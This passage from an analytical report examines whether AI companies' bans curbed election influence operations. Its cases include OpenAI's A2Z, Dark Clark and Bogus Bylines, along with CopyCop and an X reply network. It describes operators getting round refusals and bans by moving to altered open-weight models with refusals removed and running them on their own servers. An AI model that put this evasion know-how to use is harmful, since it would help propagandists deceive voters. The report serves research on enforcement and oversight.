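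According to OpenAI, A2Z relied on one supplier for so many steps that a single ban stopped most of them. Before AI, an operation of this size would probably have needed a large team, with the wages and risk of leaks that involves. But a team can keep working after it loses a tool, whereas software that gets its text from an API stops when it loses access, at least until someone connects it to another API.

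This is good evidence that the ban reduced A2Z's output. It is much weaker evidence that the ban reduced reach, because the network's many posts had very few readers to begin with. If each of the 150 accounts in the sample had had 20 followers, with no overlap, the total would have been 3,000.

Even the accounts' silence could have had a cause other than the ban. OpenAI suspected that A2Z was a commercial service, so a client may have stopped paying. The other companies that received OpenAI's information may have restricted some of the accounts, although they can't have shut down the ones that came back. The gap was also oddly long, since a competent programmer can switch to another company's model in days and A2Z's accounts were quiet for more than two months. The operator may have lacked the skill or been in no hurry.

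To separate these possibilities, OpenAI would have needed several networks like A2Z that were equally active and equally dependent on its models. It would have had to ban some, preferably chosen at random, and leave the rest running. It could then have compared how much the banned and unbanned networks posted over the summer and how many real people responded. No company could easily defend leaving covert operations running during an election to serve as a control group.

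A better test would compare accounts within one network, where OpenAI's models wrote posts for some accounts and human staff or another company's model wrote them for the rest. All the accounts would be working for the same client during the same summer. If only the accounts that relied on OpenAI stopped posting on the day of the ban, the ban would probably be the reason, though the result would be harder to interpret if the operator moved staff between the two groups. OpenAI published no such comparison for A2Z.

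### The fake "Russian troll"

The post that spread most widely of those described in the October 2024 report was a hoax about AI. In mid-June, someone, probably in the United States, was using one of OpenAI's models to start arguments on X about subjects such as fantasy games, motorcycles and whether the earth is flat. The main instruction to the model was usually to be argumentative.

On 18 June the same X account posted what looked like an error message. It contained an instruction in Russian to argue for the Trump administration in English, and it seemed to show that the user had run out of credits for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model. Many people concluded that a Russian bot had exposed itself. But the code in the message was invalid and contained the wrong name for the model. OpenAI established that its models had not produced the message, and thought a person had typed it.

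In a screenshot, the original hoax post had five reposts, 14 quotes and three likes. Posts about it spread at least a thousand times further, reached Reddit and LinkedIn, and prompted questions from journalists. OpenAI rated the hoax at the upper end of Category Three and would have considered Category Four if mainstream media had amplified it. Stop News was the only real operation in the report rated Category Three, and OpenAI later lowered it to Category Two.

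A single account with no network reached more people than A2Z did with hundreds of accounts. People shared the post because they liked the story. OpenAI thought it appealed to a belief that Russian trolls are human and sometimes "laughably inept". The company banned the person's OpenAI account after investigating, and X suspended their account there, but by then the joke had already spread. A ban on model use could not have prevented this, because no model wrote the part that spread.

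### What the Breakout Scale misses

The hoax also shows a limit of the scale. It scored a three after getting people to believe something false about a Russian bot, but it would have scored the same if everyone who shared it had known it was fake. The scale measures how far an operation spreads, not whether it changes anyone's mind or vote. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, called engagement by third parties an "imperfect but important" indicator of impact. That is fair, because an operation can't persuade people who never see it, but people can also see it without being persuaded.

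Category Two also covers very different results. STORM-2035 was in it because it posted on several platforms and hardly anybody reacted. The Rwandan network was placed in the same category because its hashtags sometimes trended nationally. But the ruling party's official account, with more than 300,000 followers, was using one of those hashtags, and OpenAI concluded that it could not tell from public data how much the AI-written posts had contributed. The posts may have had no effect, or they may have put a hashtag in front of everyone in Rwanda who looked at the trends on those days.

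Measures of reach barely capture private activity, such as Bet Bot's direct messages. OpenAI rated only the public part of an operation that involved an X account called Focus Lens News, and found too little evidence to assess the operation's social engineering, meaning attempts to trick particular people. The account had 17,000 followers, but it was created in 2014, tweeted for three days and then went silent for almost a decade. OpenAI thought this pattern was typical of hijacked accounts, so the followers may never have chosen to follow the operation.

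The scale also doesn't measure what an operation has built for later use. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* exposed accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (2026) describes the institute as a fake think tank that published copied research and credited articles to researchers who had not written them. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category Three. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, agreed that the reach was modest but considered the infrastructure substantial. The institute's website was still publishing after OpenAI banned the accounts.

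OpenAI grades its own cases. It chooses which ones to publish, collects most of the evidence and assigns the rating. A low rating is convenient for a company that sells the model, because it implies that misuse did little harm. OpenAI had a further interest in June 2026, when it reported on Chinese networks that criticised American data centres. CyberScoop pointed out that it was not a neutral party, since it was raising money to build data centres. OpenAI rated those networks one and two and did not claim that foreign propaganda was behind the opposition to data centres, so it at least did not exaggerate their influence in its own favour.

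OpenAI's first rating of Stop News was too high, apparently against its own interest. But outside investigators could find that error because the evidence was on public web pages, and nobody outside OpenAI could check a rating that depended on prompts.

### Other counts of AI in the 2024 elections

Researchers without access to OpenAI's records also found that AI had played a smaller part in the elections than many people had feared. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI-made political content from that year's elections. For each case, they looked at what AI had been used for and estimated what similar content would have cost without it.

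Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Journalists in Venezuela, for instance, used AI-generated presenters to protect themselves from the government. For the deceptive half, the two thought a video editor or voice actor could have made something similar, often for a few hundred dollars. They concluded that demand for misinformation matters more than supply, because people readily accept a crude fake that agrees with what they already think.

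The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, counted incidents instead. In May 2024 its researchers reported signs of AI-enabled interference in 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023. By September they had confirmed 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes around the British general election, and 11 around the European Parliament and French elections combined. They found no evidence that this material had measurably changed an election result. After the US election they repeated that finding, but attributed it mainly to a lack of data on voter behaviour. They also thought that AI fakes had shaped the American debate by amplifying other false claims.

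Meta reported in December 2024 that, across the major elections it had monitored, AI content about elections, politics and social issues made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation rated by its fact-checking partners. It also reported removing about 20 new covert influence operations that year, and judged that generative AI had given such operations only incremental gains.

These counts include only content that someone recognized as AI-made. People are more likely to recognize a president's cloned voice than a twelve-word comment praising Azerbaijan's gas exports. Meta's percentage also depends on what fact-checkers chose to examine, and they have little reason to rate an opinion that contains no factual claim. So the reviews are better evidence about deepfakes than about networks like A2Z.

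Many of the AI fakes in the 2024 elections came from image and voice tools with weak safeguards. If content from these poorly policed tools also had no measurable effect on results, strict enforcement can't be the main reason that AI content had no such effect in 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation, that propagandists never lacked inexpensive content, fits both strictly and poorly policed tools.

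### Two operations that reached further

Until October 2026, OpenAI had reported a long series of operations with low ratings. That month, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* disclosed one operation in Category Five and another in Category Four.

The Category Five case, which OpenAI named Dark Clark, was the Russian campaign behind the fake Social Research Center. The name comes from Mia Clark, an invented person the operators used to hire and pay researchers. OpenAI called the campaign the most complex attempt to run a front identity that it had disrupted. The centre published more than 60 articles, according to Lautman.

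The rating itself came from a prominent politician's response, which is enough for a five on the Breakout Scale. The operators say that in May 2026 they sent schools an email that appeared to come from an education authority in Lima. It told them to hold events about Ukraine and to feature Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. Huo recounts that a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

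Other fakes also drew official reactions. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, describes a fake audio clip released during protests in Bolivia, in which an employee of the state water company seemed to say the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. In another fake clip, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians.

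The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors. They also used it to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, but in most instances OpenAI did not see them using its models to create campaign material. Their reports are unreliable evidence of success. They claimed credit for anti-government graffiti in Buenos Aires and for a false story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Earlier investigators had linked both to Politology, a successor to the Wagner mercenary group's influence network. OpenAI could not tell whether the operators were inflating their achievements or belonged to Politology. As Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes, OpenAI warned against taking their claims at face value. It looked for published articles that matched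 them.

The Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, used AI much more directly to produce what it published. Its operators worked under seven false names and wrote their prompts mainly in Persian. They had ChatGPT polish long English articles about the war between the United States and Iran, then draft emails offering them to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets, published between July 2025 and October 2026. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes a column in a small Florida newspaper under one of the seven names, the supposed freelance writer Ervin B. Hoskins. Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles under four of the names, according to NBC News.

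OpenAI gave the articles a four and the operation's social media comments a two. The articles often attracted few comments or reactions, so their rating reflects where they appeared more than any visible response from readers. Antoniuk reports that one outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but that is only an upper limit on how many people might have seen a link there. Thousands of people shared the "Russian troll" hoax, which scored a three.

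Even so, the Iranian operators got articles into real publications, while the batches of comments they produced with the same model and posted from fake accounts reached few people, if any. Across the 30 covert influence operations it had exposed since 2024, OpenAI found that those that placed material in established media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts. Three of the four election networks in 2024 had relied entirely or mainly on such accounts, and STORM-2035 published its articles on its own websites. One would therefore expect their reach to be low with or without bans.

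How much AI added is less clear. OpenAI thought both operations closely resembled complex ones from before generative AI, except that AI made some of the work easier. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told Huo that AI was more than a shortcut for the Iranians because it helped them write English that editors accepted as authentic, which a similar operation would have struggled to do a few years earlier. He may well be right, since editors care more about polished prose than people scrolling past a reply do. If so, withdrawing the model could hurt an operation like Bogus Bylines more than it hurt A2Z's reach, provided the company acts early.

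OpenAI acted too late in this case. The articles had been appearing for about fifteen months when it announced the bans. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that one of the false names, Michael Harrison, had already come up in March 2026, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. The operation kept placing articles after that.

A ban could do even less against Dark Clark. It ended ChatGPT's help with the operators' paperwork, but schools, reporters and a politician had already reacted, and the researchers in Latin America did not need ChatGPT to do their jobs. The case also makes the 2024 ratings less reassuring. OpenAI learned about its most successful operation largely because the operators used ChatGPT to describe their work to their bosses, which Linvill said "helped get them caught". If they had written those reports themselves, OpenAI would have seen much less of the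 operation, and its highest published rating might still be four.

A ban also does not remove what an operation has already published. Middle East Monitor took down its pages for the fake authors, but when Huo reported the story, Hoskins's posts were still on Daily Kos, an American political site that lets anyone publish in its community section.

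## What did the companies miss, and where did banned operators go?

Two networks that wrote heavily about the 2024 US election are missing from the cases OpenAI published that year. One posted replies on X under the names of hundreds of invented conservatives. The other, known as CopyCop, was a Russian group of fake news sites. Both seem to have started with OpenAI's models and then moved to altered open-weight models that refused fewer requests and that no company could ban them from using.

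Nobody has shown that OpenAI banned either operator, and both had other reasons to move. Neither is therefore a clear example of displacement, in which a banned operator moves to another model or service.

### The reply network on X

*Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) described a network of at least 686 X accounts that had posted more than 130,000 times. The two Clemson University researchers published the report on 30 September, five weeks before the election. They date the network's first post to 23 January 2024, although their summary gives March.

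The accounts had European-sounding names and profile pictures of Donald Trump, Christian symbols, soldiers or families. Few had biographies, and those were short, such as "Christ is King!" Somebody had apparently matched the banner images to the profile pictures by hand. The accounts only replied to real people's posts and did not answer anyone who wrote back.

| Target | Position | Main activity |
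|---|---|---|
| Presidential race | For Trump, against Biden and later Harris and Walz | From late June, with more than 1,000 replies on some days |
| Republican Senate primary in Ohio | For Frank LaRose, against Bernie Moreno | More than 1,200 posts around the March vote |
| Republican House primary in Arizona | For Blake Masters, against Abraham Hamadeh | More than 2,800 posts around the July vote |
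| Senators Bob Casey, Jon Tester and Sherrod Brown | Against | Short periods in May and June |
| Senator Tammy Baldwin | Against | Most of the year, with a break in May and June |
| World Health Organization pandemic treaty | Against | May |
| North Carolina's voter identification law | For | Three periods between March and September |

Both candidates the network supported in the Republican primaries lost. Most of the posts were opinions, and few contained outright falsehoods, so fact-checkers would have found little to correct. The accounts also posted often about football, hockey, basketball and baseball, probably to look like ordinary users.

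By mid-September the whole network had received 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or roughly one reaction for every 23 posts. The accounts had an average of 23.8 followers, most of them apparently fake. The network failed by the measures OpenAI applied to A2Z, but a reply under a senator's post gets seen even if its author has no followers. A typical reply from this network had several dozen views, which could add up to millions over 130,000 posts. Linvill and Warren compare the replies to yard signs, which also get no response but are meant to suggest that a candidate has supporters in the neighbourhood.

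The researchers identified the operator's models from mistakes in its posts. On 7 May, one account replied to Sherrod Brown by introducing itself as an AI language model trained by OpenAI. From June, posts included the name of a different, open-weight model, which its developer had tuned to refuse fewer requests. Some posts ended with a note on how the text complied with the user's request. Others contained odd phrases that made sense only as fragments of instructions the developer had published for use with the model.

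The evidence for the altered model is much stronger than the evidence for the OpenAI model. Many posts contained signs of the altered model, in several different forms. The OpenAI identification rests largely on a model's output about itself. Such output is not always reliable, because some open-weight models were trained on ChatGPT's answers and name OpenAI as their maker. An OpenAI model is still the most natural reading of the May post.

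The report does not explain the switch or mention a ban. OpenAI might have closed the account, or its model might have refused too many requests. The operator might also have wanted to save money or keep the prompts private. The change did not slow the network down. Its output rose sharply in mid-June, although the approaching debate between Biden and Trump could also explain the increase.

Linvill and Warren doubted that one enthusiast could have run the network, given its size and the technical skill involved. They also doubted that a foreign government would care about a House primary in Arizona or a voting law in North Carolina. They thought it "possible, if not likely" that the campaign was domestic, but did not identify who ran it.

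### What AI did for DCWeekly

CopyCop's history is better documented, partly because one of its sites, DCWeekly, left an almost complete record of when it adopted AI. The site posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Until September 2023 it copied articles word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT, replacing the original outlet's name with its own. Around 20 September the wording became original, though the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories other outlets had published the same day. One article included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

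This allowed Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), including Linvill and Warren, to compare the same propagandists with and without AI. In *Generative propaganda*, they analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. The comparison is cautious because the team used a busier period as its baseline, before output dropped in the two months leading up to the switch.

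The model also let the operators use a wider range of sources. When they only copied articles, they needed ones that already had the slant they wanted. With a model to translate and rewrite, they could take a report from Fox News or a Russian-language outlet and make it cynical about NATO. They also had the model score articles for importance, presumably to choose which ones to rewrite.

Wack and colleagues measured variety with a statistical model that gave each article a probability p for each of 28 topics. They then calculated the article's entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero if the article belongs entirely to one topic and rises as it spreads over more. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This shows that individual articles mixed more topics, not necessarily that the site covered more subjects, though its wider choice of sources suggests that it did. Guns and crime also came up more often,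 even after the team allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

To test persuasion, the researchers picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it, and showed them to 880 American adults. Both sets made readers considerably more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. These results make a large loss of quality unlikely, though a study of this size can't rule out a small one.

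The team acknowledges that the 2.4 figure might include the effect of other changes at the site. The survey also showed people articles that few of them would otherwise have seen. DCWeekly's successes came instead from fabricated stories. It helped spread more than a dozen, including one claiming that Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, which tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated on social media. The rewritten news mainly served to make the site look real to people who followed links to such stories.

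### From OpenAI's models to a private server

The BBC and Clemson exposed DCWeekly in December 2023. By March 2024, Insikt Group, the research division of the security company Recorded Future, had found twelve related sites with names like the Boston Times and the London Crier. *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (Insikt Group, 2024) puts their output at more than 19,000 articles, not counting DCWeekly's. Most of the sites seemed to publish automatically, once an hour. More than 90 articles on one site included the operators' instructions to the model. Based on these and other traces, the company judged that the operators were very likely using OpenAI's models.

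Recorded Future published its findings on CopyCop, a Russia-linked network, on 9 May 2024. Over the next three days the network's operators registered 120 new web addresses, nearly all of them for sites about American politics, with names using words such as "patriotic" and "conservative". Insikt Group's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) describes more than 1,000 invented journalists on these sites. By late May the network's sites had mentioned Trump about 47 times as often as Emmanuel Macron, previously a favourite target, who had 155 mentions. The operators had moved most of their hosting from Russia to the United States and left fewer signs of AI in the text. They had also dropped the traffic-counting software that had helped investigators find them, so they knew less about how many people visited.

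OpenAI's first report on influence operations came out three weeks after Recorded Future's. CopyCop wasn't in that report or among the cases OpenAI described in October. OpenAI may have acted against CopyCop without saying so publicly, since it described only some of the operations it disrupted that year.

By September 2025 Recorded Future thought CopyCop's operators were running altered copies of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, on their own machines. Insikt Group's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) bases this mainly on evidence about John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer in Moscow with long-standing ties to CopyCop's websites. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that "there are no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news". He also mentioned an uncensored version of Llama. A French television interview showed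 him with code that calls software for running models locally, and a web address linked to him had a login page for software of this kind.

The company then tried to identify the exact model. One article had included a message giving its model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023, close to the March 2023 cutoff of the Llama model the company suspected. The company named two altered versions of that model, mainly because they were the most popular ones available, so this identification is little more than an informed guess. One of the two belongs to the same family as the model that the reply network on X had adopted.

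### Does anyone else support this account?

Recorded Future sells protection against threats like CopyCop, so it has an interest in making them look serious. Governments and academics have since confirmed much of what it reported, though some of their findings differ from its own.

On 31 December 2024, the U.S. Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation, and its director (*Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*). According to the Treasury, the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, directed the centre's work on the US election and helped pay for it. The money went towards a server for generative AI tools, at least 100 false news sites and part of the rent for the apartment that housed the server. The centre also manipulated a video to make baseless accusations against a vice-presidential candidate.

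The U.S. Treasury's notice does not name Dougan, CopyCop or any AI model. Insikt Group connects the notice to Dougan's server, citing The Washington Post as well as the Treasury. The Treasury wrote that the server was meant to help the centre avoid foreign web-hosting companies that would block it, and did not mention refusals or bans by AI developers.

In May 2025, VIGINUM confirmed Dougan's involvement and gave new details about a possible officer in GRU Unit 29155 whom others had accused of financing the campaign. Recorded Future treats CopyCop and Storm-1516 as one network, while VIGINUM's full report treats CopyCop as a network of sites that takes part in Storm-1516's operations. VIGINUM's distinction is more useful for judging what AI contributed, because it separates the machine-written articles from the fabricated stories they surrounded.

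The claim about Llama has weaker support. For *Propaganda Forensics* (2026), Icard, Vuichard and colleagues collected 2,646 French articles from 84 of the sites. On 50 of the sites they found text that looked like stray instructions or comments from a model, which leaves little doubt that AI was involved. Language models tend to make fewer changes when they rewrite AI-written text than when they rewrite a person's. To narrow down which model was used, the researchers had seven models rewrite the propaganda and 2,385 ordinary French news articles, and measured how much each model changed.

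All three Llama models that Recorded Future suspected changed the propaganda less, as expected. So did two models that no one had suspected, one from the French company Mistral and another based on it, and the difference was largest for Mistral's own model. Of the remaining two models, one showed the reverse and the other showed no clear difference. The result is consistent with the operators having used Llama, but it doesn't single out Llama as the source. The operators might have used Mistral's models too, or the two families might just behave alike in this test.

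The models were open-weight, so the researchers could run the test on their own machines. Meta's licence for Llama banned disinformation, but when people ran the model on their own machines, Meta had no account it could close.

### Stories that needed little AI

CopyCop's AI-written articles were barely shared on social media in the spring of 2024. Insikt Group expected human-made material to matter more, and had already seen one example, an April story in the London Crier. It claimed that Zelensky had bought Highgrove House, a former residence of King Charles, for £20 million. One post about the story drew more than 250,000 views in a day.

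VIGINUM examined 77 operations that Storm-1516 carried out between August 2023 and March 2025. Usually, a throwaway or paid account first posted a video, sometimes a deepfake and sometimes a scene with amateur actors. A foreign news outlet might then publish the claim, probably for money, before pro-Russian influencers spread it. The SGDSN report counts at least 20 operations against elections, at least 12 of them against the American election. Some accused Harris and Walz of causing road accidents, taking drugs or committing sexual assault. Others invented attacks on Trump voters or the destruction of Trump ballots.

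Two weeks before the European Parliament election, the network released a video in which a woman posing as a German Green activist accused Ursula von der Leyen of helping a Russian metals company get around sanctions. During the French snap election, CopyCop's operators copied the website of Macron's coalition and added an offer of €100 to anyone who voted for it. The page told voters to claim the money by sending their social security numbers to the party's real email address. Somebody could have made the page in an afternoon with a web address and a copied design, even if AI companies had caught every propagandist that summer.

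AI companies may now have more influence over Storm-1516's videos, because the network uses AI to make more of them. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks* cites a Microsoft count of more than 1,000 AI-generated videos from the network in the first three months of 2026. An AI company could act on those videos only if the operators made them with its hosted service.

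The network has kept growing. Recorded Future counted over 300 new sites in the first nine months of 2025. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) examines 45 campaigns against Armenia since spring 2025. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that US Vice-President JD Vance repeated one of the network's stories. That would put the story in Category Five on the Breakout Scale.

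### What followed a refusal

The reply network and CopyCop switched models without OpenAI seeing it. In a case from late 2025, an operator whose request OpenAI's model had refused came back and wrote about what happened next, so the company was able to see it.

In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, after the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, the user had asked for help with a plan to discredit her. She became prime minister that month. Under the plan, fake accounts would post negative comments about her, accuse her of far-right sympathies, and stir up anger about the cost of living and American tariffs. The plan also called for emails to Japanese politicians, sent in the names of invented foreign residents, complaining about her views on immigration,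 and for posts describing life in Inner Mongolia favourably.

ChatGPT refused, and the user stopped writing. At the end of October the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead. The report covered five of the six parts, all but Inner Mongolia, and mentioned a hashtag that called Takaichi a "right-wing symbiont". Investigators found the hashtag on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, in posts starting in late October. None of the material seemed to come from OpenAI's models. One Pixiv account had labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, so the operators or someone working with them probably had another image generator.

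The refusal delayed the campaign by two weeks at most, and perhaps not at all, since the staff could have been preparing while their colleague was asking ChatGPT for advice. The campaign then failed for other reasons. No YouTube video that OpenAI found had more than four views, and the most viewed picture on Pixiv had 108. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days.

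The user's colleagues also had tools other than ChatGPT. The status reports described a much larger effort, with 300 people in one province and locally run models used for monitoring, translation and writing. One report listed DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, which are Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI could not confirm this, and an official writing for superiors may have wanted to sound up to date. But if it is right, the operation did not need to find another model when ChatGPT refused, because it already had others. The user seems to have kept ChatGPT mostly for editing reports.

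The user's updates also led investigators to revealscum.com, a site OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage when it banned accounts from that operation in May 2024. Some eighteen months later, a person who evidently knew the same campaign from the inside was using ChatGPT. The public evidence doesn't show whether this was a banned user who had returned or a colleague who had never lost access, though the difference would have mattered little to the organisation behind the campaign.

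### When does a ban make a difference?

A ban stops an operation for good only if the operator can't find another model or doesn't think switching is worth the trouble. It is hard to find a 2024 operation for which either was clearly true. Even A2Z, which depended on OpenAI for almost everything, had accounts posting again by late August, and Kennedy's campaign chatbot returned as soon as its operators found another supplier.

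Delay is a more realistic aim, and its value depends on timing. A2Z stayed silent through three elections. Losing two months matters much less to an operation trying to wear down support for Ukraine over several years. The delay can also be very short when operators are prepared. CopyCop's operators took three days to register replacements for sites that Recorded Future had just identified.

A ban can also leave an operator with a worse or more expensive tool. The GRU reportedly had to pay for a server and somewhere to keep it. An intelligence agency can easily afford that, especially as the suspected Llama models are small enough to run on one good graphics card. The operator of the reply network also managed to switch, probably without a government's help. Lack of skill is likely to be a greater obstacle than money, because somebody has to set up the model and keep it working every day.

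Insikt Group argues that the operators also got lower-quality output, since altering a model to remove its refusals can make it worse at following instructions. CopyCop's operators struggled to get the model to produce text in the format they needed, and they published some of its confused replies as news. But they had made similar mistakes with what were very likely OpenAI's models, publishing more than 90 articles on one site with the instructions still attached. Much of the problem was that nobody read the articles before they went online.

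The work was also easy. A small model can rewrite a news story with a slant or write one angry sentence about a senator. DCWeekly got its 2.4-fold increase in output from a version of GPT-3, which was already old in 2023.

A ban may also change little except who can see the operation. Once operators run their own copy of a model, investigators can see only what appears in public. Investigators could still identify an altered model in the cases of CopyCop and the reply network, but only because the operators were careless. If operators become more careful, a company may record fewer influence operations on its service each year while the total number stays the same or rises.

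Deciding when to ban an account is also difficult. If OpenAI had banned the Chinese user on the day of the refusal, it probably would not have received the status report two weeks later or learned about the campaign and its hashtag. OpenAI has not explained whether it left the account open deliberately. Waiting made sense in hindsight because the operation reached almost nobody, but it would have been harder to defend if the user had been getting useful help in the meantime.

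To show that a ban caused an operator to switch models, we would need to know when the ban took place, which models the operator used before and after it, and what happened to the output. For the reply network, all of this is fairly well established except the ban. For CopyCop, even the date of the switch is uncertain. It happened sometime between early 2024 and later that year, by which time CopyCop had its own server. In both cases, OpenAI could clarify whether there was a ban by disclosing whether it had closed an account.

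The threat of enforcement can also push operators away before any ban. Dougan disliked the political bias he saw in Western models, and the centre in Moscow expected foreign hosting companies to block it. Both started looking for alternatives of their own without first being suspended. This may have made their work somewhat harder, but OpenAI also lost whatever it could have learned from having them as customers.

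### Developers and operators outside the search

Almost all the public information about the models these two networks used came from universities, a security company and governments. Few AI developers published cases in 2024, and a developer that publishes none may be investigating privately or may not be investigating at all.

Governments have directed most of their demands at parties other than AI developers. The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) says social media platforms must help counter Storm-1516 but makes no demands of AI developers.

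Domestic operators are hard to find for a different reason. Several of the clues that helped OpenAI with Chinese and Iranian networks, such as the language of the prompts and the hours of work, reveal foreigners posing as locals. An American running fake American personas writes in English and works American hours. The Treasury can also do little about such a person, since it acted against the Moscow centre under an order on foreign interference.

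Some operations involve both foreign and American participants. Dougan is a US citizen, and according to the U.S. Treasury, the GRU also paid a network of helpers inside the United States. An investigator who finds one of them may mistake them for an ordinary American customer who has strong opinions and runs many websites.

Linvill and Warren wondered how many networks like the one on X remained unidentified. They could describe this one in detail because its software repeatedly left identifying text in the posts. A more careful operator using the same model and 686 accounts would have left them much less evidence.

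## Could anyone outside the companies check their claims?

OpenAI could say whether it ever banned the people behind CopyCop, but in 2024 nobody could force it to. No US federal law required AI companies to report the influence operations they found or to show anyone the evidence. Outsiders could check whatever had reached the public web, but they had to trust the company about the rest. OpenAI and 26 other companies had promised transparency in a voluntary agreement, but the agreement gave nobody a way to enforce that promise.

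### The AI Elections Accord

Twenty technology companies announced the AI Elections Accord on 16 February 2024 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. Its official title is *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*. Seven more companies joined later. The conference lists most of the big developers among the 27, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, along with Stability AI, ElevenLabs, TikTok, Snap and X. Midjourney and xAI are not on the list. A few signatories, such as the chip designer Arm, had a less obvious part in elections.

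The companies made eight commitments that ran "through 2024". They promised to develop technology to mark or recognise AI-made media, assess their models for risks, try to detect deceptive content on their platforms, and seek to "appropriately address" what they found. They also promised to share methods with one another, tell the public what they were doing, keep talking to academics and civil society groups, and support public education.

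The accord's commitments applied only to convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that faked candidates or election officials, or that misled voters about when, where and how to vote. They did not cover text, so they excluded STOIC's invented biographies, A2Z's replies, CopyCop's rewritten news and most of what OpenAI described in its 2024 threat reports. The accord also left out models meant for research or mainly for business customers.

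O'Brien and Swenson (2024), in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, called the agreement "largely symbolic" and pointed out that no company had promised to ban or remove deepfakes. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told them that each company "quite rightly has its own set of content policies" and that nobody wanted to impose a straitjacket. That is a fair reason not to write one set of content rules for a chip designer and a social network. But a company can keep its own rules and still publish how often it enforces them, so Clegg's point doesn't explain why the accord had no reporting deadlines, common measures, audits or penalties.

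Larry Norden and David Evan Harris made a similar complaint that spring for the Brennan Center, a left-leaning American think tank. About half of the signatories had made much the same promises to the Biden administration the previous summer, but the companies had reported so little that nobody could judge whether they had kept those promises. Norden and Harris wanted monthly reports that would include how often a company stopped users from creating election content, how many people it employed to investigate threats, which languages those people spoke, and which of its systems state actors had used.

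### Three chances to report

A year after the signing, the Brennan Center tried to establish what the companies had done. Its *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) draws on three occasions when signatories could describe their progress. In May 2024 Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to ask how they were carrying out the accord. In September the accord's website published updates from the companies that sent them. In December the Brennan Center wrote to all 27 signatories.

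The researchers compared every response with the eight commitments and rated each commitment as met, partly met, or not met/not reported. They accepted the companies' statements without trying to verify them. They also excused companies from commitments that did not apply to their products, so they did not expect Arm, for example, to have a policy on deepfakes.

Even on these terms, the companies' reporting was poor. Warner got some information from 85 per cent of them, but fewer than half sent an update to the accord's website, and only 12 answered the Brennan Center. Across the three occasions, the companies addressed an average of 66.4 per cent of the commitments.

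Those percentages measure what the companies reported, which may differ considerably from what they did. According to the review's appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 65.5 per cent of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had sent no report. Some of them may have done the work without reporting it. The review rated Google's media literacy work "partly met" based on one vague sentence Google wrote for the accord's website, and "met" based on what Google told Warner about a €25 million investment and other specific projects.

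The method could also make a company look better than it should, because a review that accepts claims without testing them would not detect a safeguard that exists but doesn't work. ElevenLabs answered all three times, but its safeguards had largely failed to protect EU politicians' voices in an outside test.

Some answers contained little that anyone could verify. X told Warner that its "safety teams remain alert" to attempts at manipulation, without saying what those teams did. Stability AI cited its membership in an industry group as evidence that it was helping other companies.

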